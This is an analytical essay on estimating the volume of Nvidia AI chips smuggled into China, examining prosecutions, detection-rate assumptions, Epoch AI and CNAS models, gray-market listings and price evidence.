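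A reliable dollar figure for servers doesn't show how much computing power they contained. The Super Micro indictment refers to B200s, H100s and H200s, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). If all 80,000 chips were H100s or H200s, the entry would be 80,000 H100e, and if all were B200s, it would be about 200,000. The real range is probably narrower, because B200s cost more and the same money would have bought fewer. But the figure of 141,000 H100e assumes that half the chips were B200s, which the published charges don't confirm.

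The cases cover different periods, and Megaspeed's import records alone run from 2023 to November 2025. Adding the amounts together is reasonable for a cumulative total, but treating the sum as one year's smuggling would overstate the annual flow. A total up to the present would be too low, since none of the main cases includes a figure for 2026 shipments.

### What the cases leave out

The sum of the case amounts is too low, possibly by a lot, because it leaves out undetected schemes. The schemes that investigators find may also differ from the ones they miss. Many of the known cases involve an American supplier or a large order under a false name, which leaves records that investigators can check. Epoch AI notes that every known diversion case used middlemen. Chinese companies that arrange their own imports are therefore missing from the list, which may be because they are rare or just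 because they are harder to catch.

Some schemes are missing from the case amounts only because investigators have not finished with them. Prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants about ten months after the shipments of April and May 2025, and the gap was similar for the A100s in the Florida case. Earthmade's alleged shipments of 2023 and 2024 did not lead to public charges until October 2026. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to The Straits Times, but the first indictment to describe its role came in December 2026. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at K&L Gates, says in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) that most such investigations take years.

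Courts can also keep charges or pleas sealed while investigators look for other suspects. Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025, but the public did not learn of it until December. Nobody outside the government knows how many cases are sealed now.

These delays affect recent years most. Case amounts plotted by shipment date would tend to fall towards the present even if smuggling were growing, because many of the latest shipments would not have reached court yet. The amounts for 2025 will probably keep rising for several years.

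Other schemes may never produce an American case. US licence rules apply to re-exports from one foreign country to another, but American investigators often cannot question the people involved or get their records. Prosecutors can charge suspects abroad, as they did with Chang and Shao, but may never bring them to trial. Sellers inside China are even harder to reach because reselling the chips is legal there.

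Evidence about the chips can still turn up in China. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, they describe controlled hardware in China that does not appear in any of the main prosecutions. The servers could still have come through one of the known schemes, so adding them to the case amounts might count them twice.

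### Why more cases need not mean more smuggling

The number of cases depends on how much smuggling there is and on how hard investigators look for it. Suppose smugglers move 100,000 H100e in one year and investigators detect 10%. The cases from that year will eventually add up to 10,000 H100e. If smuggling then falls by a fifth to 80,000 but the detection rate rises to 25%, the next year's cases will add up to 20,000, twice as much as the year before.

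Enforcement has been growing. Congress gave BIS an extra $44 million to combat illegal technology exports, according to Gerut, and the agency can hire export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 fiscal year, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls. Rybicki thinks the cases so far may be "the tip of the iceberg". That may be true, but a larger staff would probably bring more cases whether or not smuggling grew.

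Penalties are an even worse guide to the total. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology smuggled to China. According to Gerut, $252 million of this came from Applied Materials, which had shipped chipmaking equipment, and $95 million from Cadence, which makes chip-design software. Those two settlements make up more than four-fifths of the money, and neither concerned AI chips.

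A single large case can also look like a trend. Without the Super Micro entry, Epoch AI's list would add up to about 141,000 H100e. The March 2026 indictment doubled that sum, although the alleged purchases took place in 2024 and 2025. A monthly tally would therefore have jumped in March 2026 only because the case was announced then.

More enforcement may also reduce smuggling by deterring some buyers and breaking up established routes, so the case total could rise while smuggling fell. But smuggling and enforcement may well have grown together since 2023. Telling which happened requires evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors, such as the prices and number of sellers inside China.

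### Is the sum at least a minimum?

The sum of the case amounts is a guaranteed minimum only if every chip in it reached China and was counted once. Investigators surely miss some smuggling, but a sum that includes failed deliveries or counts the same servers twice can still exceed the true total.

A safer minimum counts only the goods that prosecutors say reached China. In the Super Micro case, $510 million of servers would be about 29,000 H100e if they had the same mix of chips as the rest of the purchases. Earthmade's $300 million would add roughly 8,500 if its servers mostly held H100s. Hao Global adds 1,776, and the Florida A100s add 126. The total is about 39,000 H100e, or one-seventh of Epoch AI's sum. The two largest amounts are very unlikely to overlap, because Earthmade's alleged shipments ended in 2024 and the Super Micro figure covers a few weeks in 2025.

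Most of those 39,000 chips are still only alleged. If we count only arrivals backed by a guilty plea with a published quantity, the minimum falls to Hao Global's 1,776 chips. Smugglers have almost certainly moved far more, so this minimum is safe but not very useful.

Epoch AI calls its own sum "neither a ceiling nor a floor". The sum could be too high because some of the allegations may be wrong and some of the chips may not have gone to China. Epoch AI still considers it "almost certain" that the true total is higher. Even if the sum overstates the smuggling in the detected cases, it would be below the true total if investigators have missed enough other smuggling.

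How much they must have missed depends on how much of the list is real:

| What the known cases actually delivered | H100e | The total exceeds 282,000 if the detection rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the list, with no overlap | 282,000 | 100% |
| Everything, but all the Megaspeed chips overlap with Super Micro | 171,000 | 61% |
| Half of Super Micro, nothing from Megaspeed, the rest in full | About 100,000 | 36% |
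| Only the goods that prosecutors say reached China | About 39,000 | 14% |

Epoch AI's central assumption is that about 25% of smuggling has come to light. At that rate, the true total exceeds 282,000 H100e in every row but the last, where it is about 156,000. The last row is right only if nearly four-fifths of the Super Micro servers ended up outside China, which is hard to reconcile with the indictment's statement that most were diverted there. So the total is probably higher than the sum on the list.

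"Almost certain" still seems a little strong. Epoch AI's combined model gives about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000 H100e. The part based only on diversion cases gives about a 5% chance that it is below 180,000, and so a higher chance that it is below 282,000. The case for a higher total therefore depends partly on evidence from the market inside China. Since April, news of a possible Megaspeed overlap has lowered the sum, while the Earthmade charges and the report of 240,000 chips could raise it.

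## Can the total be scaled up from the detected cases?

An analyst has to assume a detection rate to get from the known leakage to a total. Epoch AI's April 2026 study does this in one of its two models, the diversion model (the other starts from sales inside China). Its median estimate is that about 530,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 90% chance that the true number is between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

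A rough calculation shows how much the total depends on the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

### Epoch AI's calculation

Epoch AI starts from its list of cases and reduces the two largest entries. It counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers for Super Micro, and between zero and 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. The middle of each range is about 106,000 H100e for Super Micro and 55,000 H100e for Megaspeed. The smaller cases add 30,000 H100e, for a total of about 190,000.

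Epoch AI then allows for false or exaggerated allegations. It assumes that about 80% of the reported volume is accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. Finally, it divides by a detection rate with a median of about 25%:

> 190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

This is a little above Epoch AI's median of 530,000. Epoch AI's full version is a Monte Carlo model, which draws each uncertain input at random many times and collects the results. It also accounts for doubts about the smaller cases, which may explain its lower median.

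The table shows what happens when one input moves to the end of its range and the others stay in the middle.

| Input | Values tried | Total in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% or 10% | 190,000 or 1.52 million |
| Megaspeed chips that reached China | None or 50,000 | 430,000 or 790,000 |
| Accuracy of the allegations | 61% or 94% | 460,000 or 710,000 |
| Super Micro servers that reached China | $1.25 billion or $2.5 billion | 500,000 or 720,000 |

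Varying the detection rate alone changes the total by a factor of eight, which accounts for nearly all of the published interval. No other input changes it by even a factor of two. Better evidence about where the Super Micro servers went would be useful but would hardly narrow the range.

The total is calculated by dividing by the detection rate, so it changes more if the true rate is below the assumed 25% than if it is above it by the same amount. If the true rate is 15%, the total rises by about 400,000 H100e. If it is 35%, the total falls by only about 175,000. The high end of the interval therefore depends on how plausible one finds it that nine-tenths of the smuggling has gone undetected.

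Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The footnote's numbers fit together better. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the median is the square root of 10 × 60, or 24.5, whereas 10 and 80 would give about 28. But the published low end of 180,000 H100e is easier to reach with a rate of 80% than with 60%, which gives about 250,000. The discrepancy has little effect on the high end of the estimated total, since both ranges start at 10%.

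### Where does the 25% come from?

Epoch AI says that evidence on the detection rates of tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced its choice. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud.

The corporate fraud figure matches the main result of *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023). The paper uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old frauds. Journalists and investors were suspicious too.

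The researchers compared 353 large companies that Andersen had audited with 2,404 that it had not. They counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their method assumes that fraud had been equally common in both groups and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. The detection rate in normal times is then the share of other companies with an exposed fraud, divided by the share among Andersen's former clients. If the shares were 1% and 3%, for example, the rate would be one-third.

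Dyck and colleagues' best estimate of the detection rate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Depending on the definition of fraud, the estimate ranges from 29% (securities fraud that auditors helped to expose) to 52% (cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission took action). In an earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) put the rate at one-quarter. All these figures are upper bounds, because some frauds at Andersen's former clients probably stayed hidden despite the scrutiny.

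There are good reasons to doubt that the 33% applies to chips. Dyck and colleagues studied large listed companies, which, unlike a shell company in Malaysia, publish audited accounts and have shareholders who can sue. The 33% is also a share of companies, whereas an estimate of leakage needs the share of chips.

Still, chip smuggling resembles fraud in some ways. Chip smugglers usually have to lie to a supplier, leaving behind certificates, invoices and emails. A suspicious seller stopped the $170 million order by Zheng, Kelly and English, much as a careful auditor might stop a fraud. In the Super Micro case, by contrast, company insiders allegedly helped deceive the people doing the checks.

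The 25% for tax evasion is harder to match to a study, because several rates could be called the detection rate for tax. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the official estimates for 2014 to 2016 in *Tax Gap* (2024). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had estimated from random audits that individuals owed $145 billion a year in tax they had not reported. Because examiners miss some evasion, the IRS also compares their results to estimate what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. That estimate is $278 billion, which implies that ordinary examiners detect about 52% of that amount.

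This rate applies only once an audit has begun. Most taxpayers are not audited in a given year, so the IRS detects a much smaller share of evasion overall. People and businesses failed to pay $496 billion in tax on time each year, and the IRS expected to collect $68 billion of it, or about 14%, through enforcement and late payments. That share is only a rough guide to detection, because some people pay late without prompting and the IRS does not collect everything it finds.

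Tax evasion through foreign shell companies may be a closer parallel. After 2008 the US government put pressure on foreign banks and offered tax evaders a way to come forward, and thousands of Americans disclosed hidden accounts. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, checked whether earlier random audits had caught any of them. Examiners had specifically checked whether 98 people who later joined the disclosure programmes were reporting foreign accounts, and had flagged fewer than five. This somewhat understates how many evaders examiners catch, because anyone already caught had less reason to come forward later. Still, the result suggests that people who use foreign intermediaries can be very hard to catch, even when an examiner is looking at their records.

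The same researchers read the public records of 178 prosecutions for offshore evasion. In at least 78% of them, the evader held the money through a shell company, trust or similar structure. If chip smuggling is like offshore evasion, its detection rate could be far below 25%. But a type of evasion that is rarely detected can still be a small part of all evasion. When Guyton and colleagues added estimates of hidden offshore income and of evasion through private businesses, total unreported income was only 11% to 29% above the standard figure.

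Economists have also studied cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or share out markets. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, cites earlier research that put a cartel's yearly chance of discovery in the United States at no more than 13% to 17%. The share eventually discovered can be much higher, because a cartel that runs a 15% risk every year for six years has a 62% chance of discovery. Davies and Ormosi measure cartels by the harm they do, which is more like counting smuggled chips than counting smuggling cases. They estimate that undetected harm is at least twice as large as detected harm, so at most a third of the total harm is detected.

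An analyst could borrow a rate as low as 14% or as high as 52%, depending on the offence and the definition. The 25% is a reasonable guess within that range, but the analogies don't rule out much of Epoch AI's interval.

### Does catching one smuggler reveal past shipments?

Epoch AI also argues for a fairly high detection rate because detecting a shipment is easier than intercepting it. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can often learn about earlier deliveries.

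Suppose a broker sends 20 shipments to China and customs has a 5% chance of stopping each one. The chance that customs stops at least one is 64%. If a single seizure leads investigators to the broker's messages and bank records, they may discover the other shipments too. Investigators could then detect more than half of the shipments sent by brokers like this one, even though customs stops only one in 20.

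The court cases support the argument to some extent. The Hao Global plea covers about eight months of exports and attempts, and the Super Micro charges cover two years of purchases, but the prosecutors' figure for the value of Super Micro servers that reached China covers only a few weeks. Smugglers can also switch companies. English allegedly tried a second Thai company after his first order failed, and Liaw allegedly suggested a Japanese company after Super Micro put a hold on Megaspeed. An investigation that starts with one buyer may miss what the same people shipped through another. The argument also doesn't apply to one-off smugglers, or to companies that import chips only for themselves and have few outsiders who could report them.

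Because cases take so long to become public, the detection rate in April 2026 was probably lower for 2025 shipments than for 2024 ones, unless enforcement had improved enough to make up for the delay. Applying one rate to both years could understate how much smuggling grew.

### Why large schemes make the multiplier unstable

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for most of the known volume, so a multiplier mostly scales up those two cases. Before the Super Micro indictment of March 2026, the discounted list would have come to about 85,000 H100e. With the same 80% accuracy and 25% detection rate, the estimated total would have been about 270,000, compared with 610,000 after the indictment. Without either case, it would have been about 100,000.

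But the indictment concerned old purchases. If the total had been 610,000 all along, the detection rate was about 11% before March and 25% afterwards. An analyst who adds new cases but keeps the rate fixed will raise the estimate after every major announcement, even when all the shipments are old. The Earthmade charges of October 2026 raise the same problem on a smaller scale. They add about 8,500 H100e to the known cases, or about 27,000 to the estimated total if the detection rate stays at 25%. Part of that increase should instead be attributed to a higher detection rate.

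Scaling up also magnifies the effect of removing a case. If Nvidia really has found nearly all of Megaspeed's hardware, the estimate falls by about 180,000 H100e, although the calculation had attributed only 55,000 of those to Megaspeed. The other 125,000 disappear because the method uses Megaspeed to estimate smuggling that nobody has detected.

Even an exact detection rate would not cure this. Take an invented market with 20 schemes, two of which move 100,000 chips each while the other 18 move 2,000 each. The true total is 236,000. Suppose investigators have a 25% chance of finding any given scheme, and an analyst who knows this multiplies whatever they find by four. The results would typically be as follows:

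| Large schemes found | Chance | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 36,000 |
| One | 38% | 436,000 |
| Both | 6% | 836,000 |

The estimates average out to the true total, but none of them is close to it. The analyst sees only one outcome, and more than half the time the estimate from it is about a sixth of the true total. Epoch AI's list looks more like the case in which investigators have found at least one very large scheme, so its multiplier may well be too large, unless there are several other schemes the size of Super Micro's. The list can't be used to tell whether there are, because it includes only the schemes that somebody found.

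Large schemes may also be easier to find, because they need more suppliers, money and warehouse space, and because prosecutors have more reason to spend years on them. In the corporate fraud study, the detection rate for securities fraud was 47% at large companies and 29% at small ones, probably because lawyers earn more by suing large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the volume moved by large chip-smuggling schemes has been detected, but only 10% of that moved by small ones. Epoch AI's discounted figures would then imply about 160,000 H100e from large schemes and 240,000 from small ones. The total of 400,000 is a third lower than the 610,000 obtained with a single rate, and most of it would come from small schemes, which hardly appear on the list.

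The biggest operators may instead be harder to detect, because they can afford shell companies, false records and help from insiders. The offshore tax evidence suggests that such methods work. If the biggest operators are harder to detect, using a single detection rate of 25% would make the estimated total too low.

### Estimating the unseen schemes from two lists

Ecologists can estimate the size of a hidden population without assuming a detection rate, using a method called capture-recapture. They trap some animals, mark and release them, and later trap a second sample. If half the animals in the second sample have marks, the first sample probably contained about half the population. The method also works with two lists drawn from the same hidden population.

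As a hypothetical example, suppose journalists have reported 12 smuggling schemes and prosecutors have charged 10, with six schemes on both lists. Journalists therefore found six of the 10 that prosecutors know about, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all schemes, their 12 imply a total of 20:

> 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 schemes

The two lists contain 16 different schemes between them, so four would remain undiscovered. The estimated total depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 30 if only four schemes were on both lists, and 15 if eight were.

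The calculation is valid only if being on one list doesn't change a scheme's chance of being on the other. Chip smuggling clearly doesn't meet this condition, because journalists write about nearly every large indictment and investigators read press coverage. Reports about Megaspeed's missing hardware came out well before the indictment that described its role. When one list influences the other in this way, the overlap grows and the estimated total is too low. An analyst could limit the press list to schemes that journalists discovered themselves, but would still not know which press reports had prompted a prosecution.

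Geography could cause the opposite error. Journalists have found many sellers by talking to dealers inside China, whereas American prosecutors mostly charge people who bought from American suppliers. If the two groups are looking at different parts of the trade, few cases will appear in both sets, and the estimated total will be too high.

Differences in size can make the estimate too low even when the lists are independent. Imagine 10 large schemes, each with an 80% chance of appearing on each list, and 40 small ones, each with a 10% chance. Each list would contain about 12 schemes, and about seven would be on both. The formula would give a total of about 21, when the real number is 50. Large schemes make up most of the overlap, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

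It can also be hard to tell whether two reports describe the same scheme. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen says that journalists at The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks in mid-2024. Each network provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. If prosecutors had a list of six schemes, one match between the lists would imply a total of 48, two matches 24, and three matches 16. With no matches, the formula would require dividing by zero.

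Nobody outside the investigations can say which of these is right, because sellers talk to journalists under invented names, as the broker "William" did, and prosecutors hide companies behind labels such as "Company-1". Failing to recognize a network that appears in both lists makes the estimated total too high. The lists may also cover different periods. A network active in mid-2024 could have closed before the Hao Global exports began that October, in which case the two lists would not be samples of one fixed population.

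Researchers have used capture-recapture on other secret activities for which there is better data. Ormosi's 2011 paper applies it to price-fixing in the European Union. He looked at how often the European Commission caught the same company again, rather than comparing two lists. His sample had 110 cases and 492 companies, 94 of them repeat offenders. He estimated that a company's yearly chance of discovery was below 20% in all but three years. The journal version, *A tip of the iceberg?* (2013), uses a dataset of 588 companies caught between 1985 and 2009, and also finds that less than a fifth of the companies in cartels are discovered.

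Ormosi suggests that the method could work for corruption, drug offences and tax evasion if there are enough repeat offenders. That condition is a serious obstacle for chips, because the controls date only from late 2022 and none of the main cases involves a defendant whom prosecutors had already charged with smuggling chips. A company that makes steel or vitamins usually keeps its name after a fine, but a smuggler can abandon a shell company and register another, which makes repeat offenders hard to recognise.

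Ormosi estimated that a European company had only about a 29% chance of remaining in the catchable group in the year after a discovery, compared with 88% in other years. Some that left had presumably stopped fixing prices, while others may have become better at hiding it. His results apply only to companies that the Commission had caught at least once. The detection rate for all companies in cartels is probably lower, since some are never caught.

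Finally, capture-recapture estimates the number of schemes, which is not enough to determine the number of chips. In the example with 20 schemes, four were undiscovered. Those four would have moved 1,600 chips in total if each was the size of the Janford Realtor exports, but 320,000 if each matched Epoch AI's estimate for Super Micro.

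## Can the total be estimated from the market inside China?

Dealers in China's gray market advertise on shopping sites and talk to reporters, so researchers can also estimate leakage from the selling side, without guessing a detection rate:

> Chips smuggled in a year = sellers × chips sold per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through sellers

The last term corrects for companies that arrange their own imports. The method also involves guesswork, because reporters can count shopfronts fairly easily but have a much harder time finding out how much each shop sells.

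### Shell companies and cloud fronts

The CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 comes from a Monte Carlo model with two smuggling routes, described in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025).

On the shell-company route, smugglers buy fairly small batches from resellers abroad, relabel the chips and send them to trading companies in China. Grunewald and Fist estimate this trade by multiplying the number of sellers in China by their average sales. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers openly advertising banned Nvidia chips in July 2024, and the researchers' searches turned up a similar number. They used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, roughly half to double that count. Some advertisers may have nothing to sell or may run several shops, while the largest dealers may not advertise.

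Grunewald and Fist used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month for average sales. The bottom of that range, about 200 a year, is roughly the average they calculated from press reports. They set the top much higher because journalists had described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because professional smugglers may have gone unreported. But reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, as Grunewald and Fist acknowledge, so a typical seller probably handles far fewer chips than those deals suggest.

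The cloud route involves real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia that order directly from chip or server makers and pass some of the hardware on to China. None of its three inputs is a measurement:

| Input | Range | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies acting as fronts | 1 to 10 | About 10 providers in each of four countries, with at most a quarter involved |
| Chips bought by each in a year | 10,000 to 100,000 | Larger orders would attract press coverage |
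| Share sent to China | 40% to 99% | An empty data centre would look suspicious |

Three front companies that each bought 32,000 chips and diverted 70% of them would add about 67,000 chips. The estimate for this route ranges from 4,000 chips with every input at its lowest to 990,000 with every input at its highest.

Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the shell-company route mattered in 2024 and a 20% chance that the cloud route did too. The other 5% covers the possibility that their framework is wrong. The alleged Super Micro scheme resembles the cloud route, so 20% may have been too low. But adding the estimates for the two routes can count some chips twice, because any that a cloud front passes to dealers in Shenzhen are already included in those dealers' sales.

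In October 2023, the same researchers gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median is 11 times as high, after a year in which journalists reported much bigger deals. Grunewald and Fist also warn that they focused on how large-scale smuggling could succeed, and so probably underestimated the difficulties.

They are less careful in describing the result. Their main text says the evidence "strongly suggests" that "at least 100,000" chips were smuggled, but their summary gives a range that starts at 10,000 and runs to several hundred thousand. Elsewhere they say only that the number more likely than not exceeded 100,000, which is what the model supports. Epoch AI gives the model's 90% interval as 20,000 to 800,000. The median is 140,000 and the distribution is roughly lognormal, so the chance that the true number is above 100,000 is only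 about 60%.

### Why the largest sellers decide the answer

Epoch AI's resale model, the counterpart to its diversion model, uses the shell-company inputs for 2024, which are 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The medians are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, which gives about 118,000 chips.

But a few sellers may be much bigger than the rest, which would pull the mean above the median. If sales follow a lognormal distribution and the range is a 95% interval, as Epoch AI treats it, the mean is about 2,700 chips per seller. Multiplying that by 75 sellers gives about 200,000 chips.

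The better figure depends on what the range of 204 to 12,000 describes. Grunewald and Fist use it to express their uncertainty about the average seller, which makes 118,000 the middle estimate. If the range instead describes how much sellers differ, a market of 75 sellers will include some small ones and some very large ones, and their sales will total about 200,000.

The choice also affects how wide the estimated range is. If all 75 sellers have the same average volume, the total could be anywhere from 15,000 to 900,000. If each seller's volume varies independently, high and low values largely cancel out, and the total will usually fall between about 150,000 and 260,000. Epoch AI considers the first range unrealistically wide and the second too narrow, so its model lets sellers differ individually but also share good and bad years.

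On these assumptions, the largest tenth of sellers (seven or eight firms) would move about 40% of the chips, and the smaller half only about 15%. The total is therefore most sensitive to the top of the range. Doubling the top from 12,000 to 24,000 chips increases the total from about 200,000 to 350,000, while doubling the bottom increases it only to about 240,000. But the top also has the least evidence, a handful of large orders that brokers described to journalists.

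| Sellers | Chips per seller in 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 200 (average in press reports) | 15,000 |
| 25 (sellers the Wall Street Journal contacted) | 1,565 (median) | 39,000 |
| 75 | 1,565 (median) | 118,000 |
| 75 | 2,700 (mean) | 200,000 |
| 150 | 2,700 (mean) | 405,000 |

For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimate of the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reports gave a count. It also raised the upper limit to 40,000 chips a year for April to July, when the H20 was banned and at least one dealer was selling on a much larger scale.

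The final step allows for chips that never pass through a dealer. Epoch AI assumes, mostly by judgment, that dealers handle 82% of the total, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%. Dividing 200,000 by 0.82 gives about 244,000 chips. The ends of the interval give 208,000 and 351,000, so this correction affects the total less than the volume per dealer does.

The model's median estimate is about 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. A rough version of the calculation comes fairly close, at 585,000. The 244,000 chips for 2024 equal about 230,000 H100e at Epoch AI's estimated mix of chip models. For 2025, 63 sellers (the middle of the wider range) with the same mean volume give about 207,000 chips after the correction. These equal about 355,000 H100e, because more of them were Blackwells. The rough total does not account for the larger sales during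 the H20 ban.

### What researchers and reporters found

Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese sites for H100s and H200s: the shopping platforms Taobao and JD.com, and Baidu Tieba, a forum that people also use as a marketplace. They ran automated searches and checked each result by hand. This left 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards.

Only some sellers on Baidu Tieba said how much stock they had. The average was about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. Applying these averages to every listing gives about 100,000 chips:

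> 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable", and it is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The average listing implies a stock of about 745 chips, but the average seller in press reports sold about 200 a year. At that rate, the stock would last almost four years. Dealers' combined stock would also equal 70% of their median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Dealers were unlikely to leave that many chips unsold when customers were ordering hundreds at a time.

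A simpler explanation is that several dealers were advertising the same servers, or hardware they hoped to obtain once a customer paid. The smuggled chips in the press reports took weeks to arrive, which suggests many dealers ordered them after making a sale. Some listings were probably fake or for counterfeit goods. However, the search covered only two chip models, and large buyers probably negotiate directly with suppliers further up the chain. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

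The newspaper interviews of 2024 have a similar weakness. The Wall Street Journal was in direct contact with 25 of the 70 or so distributors it found, many of whom said they received dozens of chips a month. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11 sellers. One said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. Interviews can show that a dealer's business exists, but not how much it sells in a year. Dealers may exaggerate to attract customers or understate sales to avoid attention, and those who agree to interviews may differ from those who refuse.

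The Financial Times report of July 2025 is more useful because it gives a value for actual sales, more than $1 billion. Epoch AI converts this into about 24,000 chips, at about $42,000 each, assuming that 55% of them were B200s. One dealer, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. At the same average price, it would have sold about 9,600 chips in roughly three months, more chips than six median sellers would sell in a year under the model. At that pace, it would sell about 38,000 a year, close to Epoch AI's raised ceiling of 40,000.

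Sales of 24,000 chips in three months would come to 96,000 in a year at the same rate, but the H20 ban made those months unusual. When Washington relaxed the ban in July, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall, and Epoch AI could not tell whether it later recovered. The newspaper's figure is probably better evidence of sales in those months than of the yearly total.

### Public purchasing records

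Some purchasing contracts from public institutions in China are open to researchers and provide another kind of evidence. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined contracts dated 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for about $1.7 million. The chips were often part of large orders covering many products, and regional resellers without a known licence to sell Nvidia products handled many of the purchases.

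A signed contract is better evidence of a purchase than an advertisement or a broker's story. But 56 chips in six and a half months is about nine a month, compared with about 8,000 a month in the Financial Times report. Private companies, which are probably the main customers, do not publish contracts like these. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips that the documents named. An analyst can't scale the 56 up to a national total without knowing what share of smuggled chips goes to public institutions.

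Some restricted chips in such records may also have entered China legally. One of the examples that C4ADS published is a contract for four A100s, which Chinese firms could import until October 2022. Another is a tender from Shanghai Maritime University, not yet awarded, that included two A800s. Nvidia had designed the A800 to comply with the original controls and could sell it in China until the rules tightened in late 2023. A purchase in 2025 shows that a chip was in China, but not when it arrived. (C4ADS has also studied shipment records, which belong with the trade statistics in the next section.)

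### One chip, several sales

Counting sales can also make the total too high because a chip may be sold several times inside China. Suppose an importer sells 1,000 chips to a wholesaler, who sells 500 to each of two dealers, and the dealers sell them all to end users. An analyst who finds all four businesses and correctly records what each one sold would count 3,000 chips, three times the true number.

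Neither Grunewald and Fist nor Epoch AI describes a correction for double counting. The effect would be small if reporters spoke mostly to dealers who supply end users, but large if they also spoke to those dealers' wholesalers. Very large orders are a particular concern because a broker who sells thousands of chips at a time may well be supplying other sellers.

Used chips can also be resold. If a Chinese company buys smuggled H100s in 2024 and sells them through a dealer in 2026 to pay for newer chips, the resale doesn't bring any more chips into the country.

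These errors raise the estimate, while unadvertised deals lower it. Nobody has measured either effect, so there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

### What do gray-market prices reveal?

Dealers also quote prices, and reporters have tracked those for a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips. In late 2025 it cost about 4 million yuan in China, according to The Next Web (2026). By the end of April 2026, Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters, it cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million). The price then passed 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to a Financial Times report excerpted in OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*.

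The steepest rise came later in the year. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a price of $2.8 million on 9 November. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that by 26 November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

The size of the premium depends on the US price used for comparison. The Next Web put that price at about $550,000 in April, while the Financial Times later gave $400,000. The Chinese price of $1.1 million was about double the first figure and nearly triple the second.

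The premium can rise whether smuggling is increasing or decreasing. It may rise because buyers want more chips, in which case smugglers will probably bring in more, or because supply has become riskier and scarcer, in which case fewer chips may be arriving. The four industry sources who spoke to Pan and colleagues described strong demand from Chinese technology companies and, at the same time, a crackdown that was drying up supply. The price alone can't show which had the larger effect on volume.

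In 2024, by contrast, Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States. A server with eight A100s could be rented for about $6 an hour in China, compared with $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Some of those A100s had arrived legally before the controls, so the low rent is weak evidence of smuggling. But together with the small premium, it suggests that supply was plentiful relative to demand. The models' estimates for that year were in the tens or hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, so the premium can be small even when many chips are smuggled.

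The reverse may have been true in late 2026. 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, relays a South China Morning Post report that put the price of a B300 server at $3 million in early December. Resellers in Shenzhen said the model had been out of stock for some time and steered buyers towards H200s, H100s and even A100s, so the $3 million was at least partly a price for servers those resellers could not deliver.

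The new US rule on remote access had also pushed customers towards renting inside China. B300 rents there rose by nearly 10% after mid-November, 方 reports, while the American rate fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. This divergence is good evidence of a shortage in China, but it doesn't show how many chips were still getting in.

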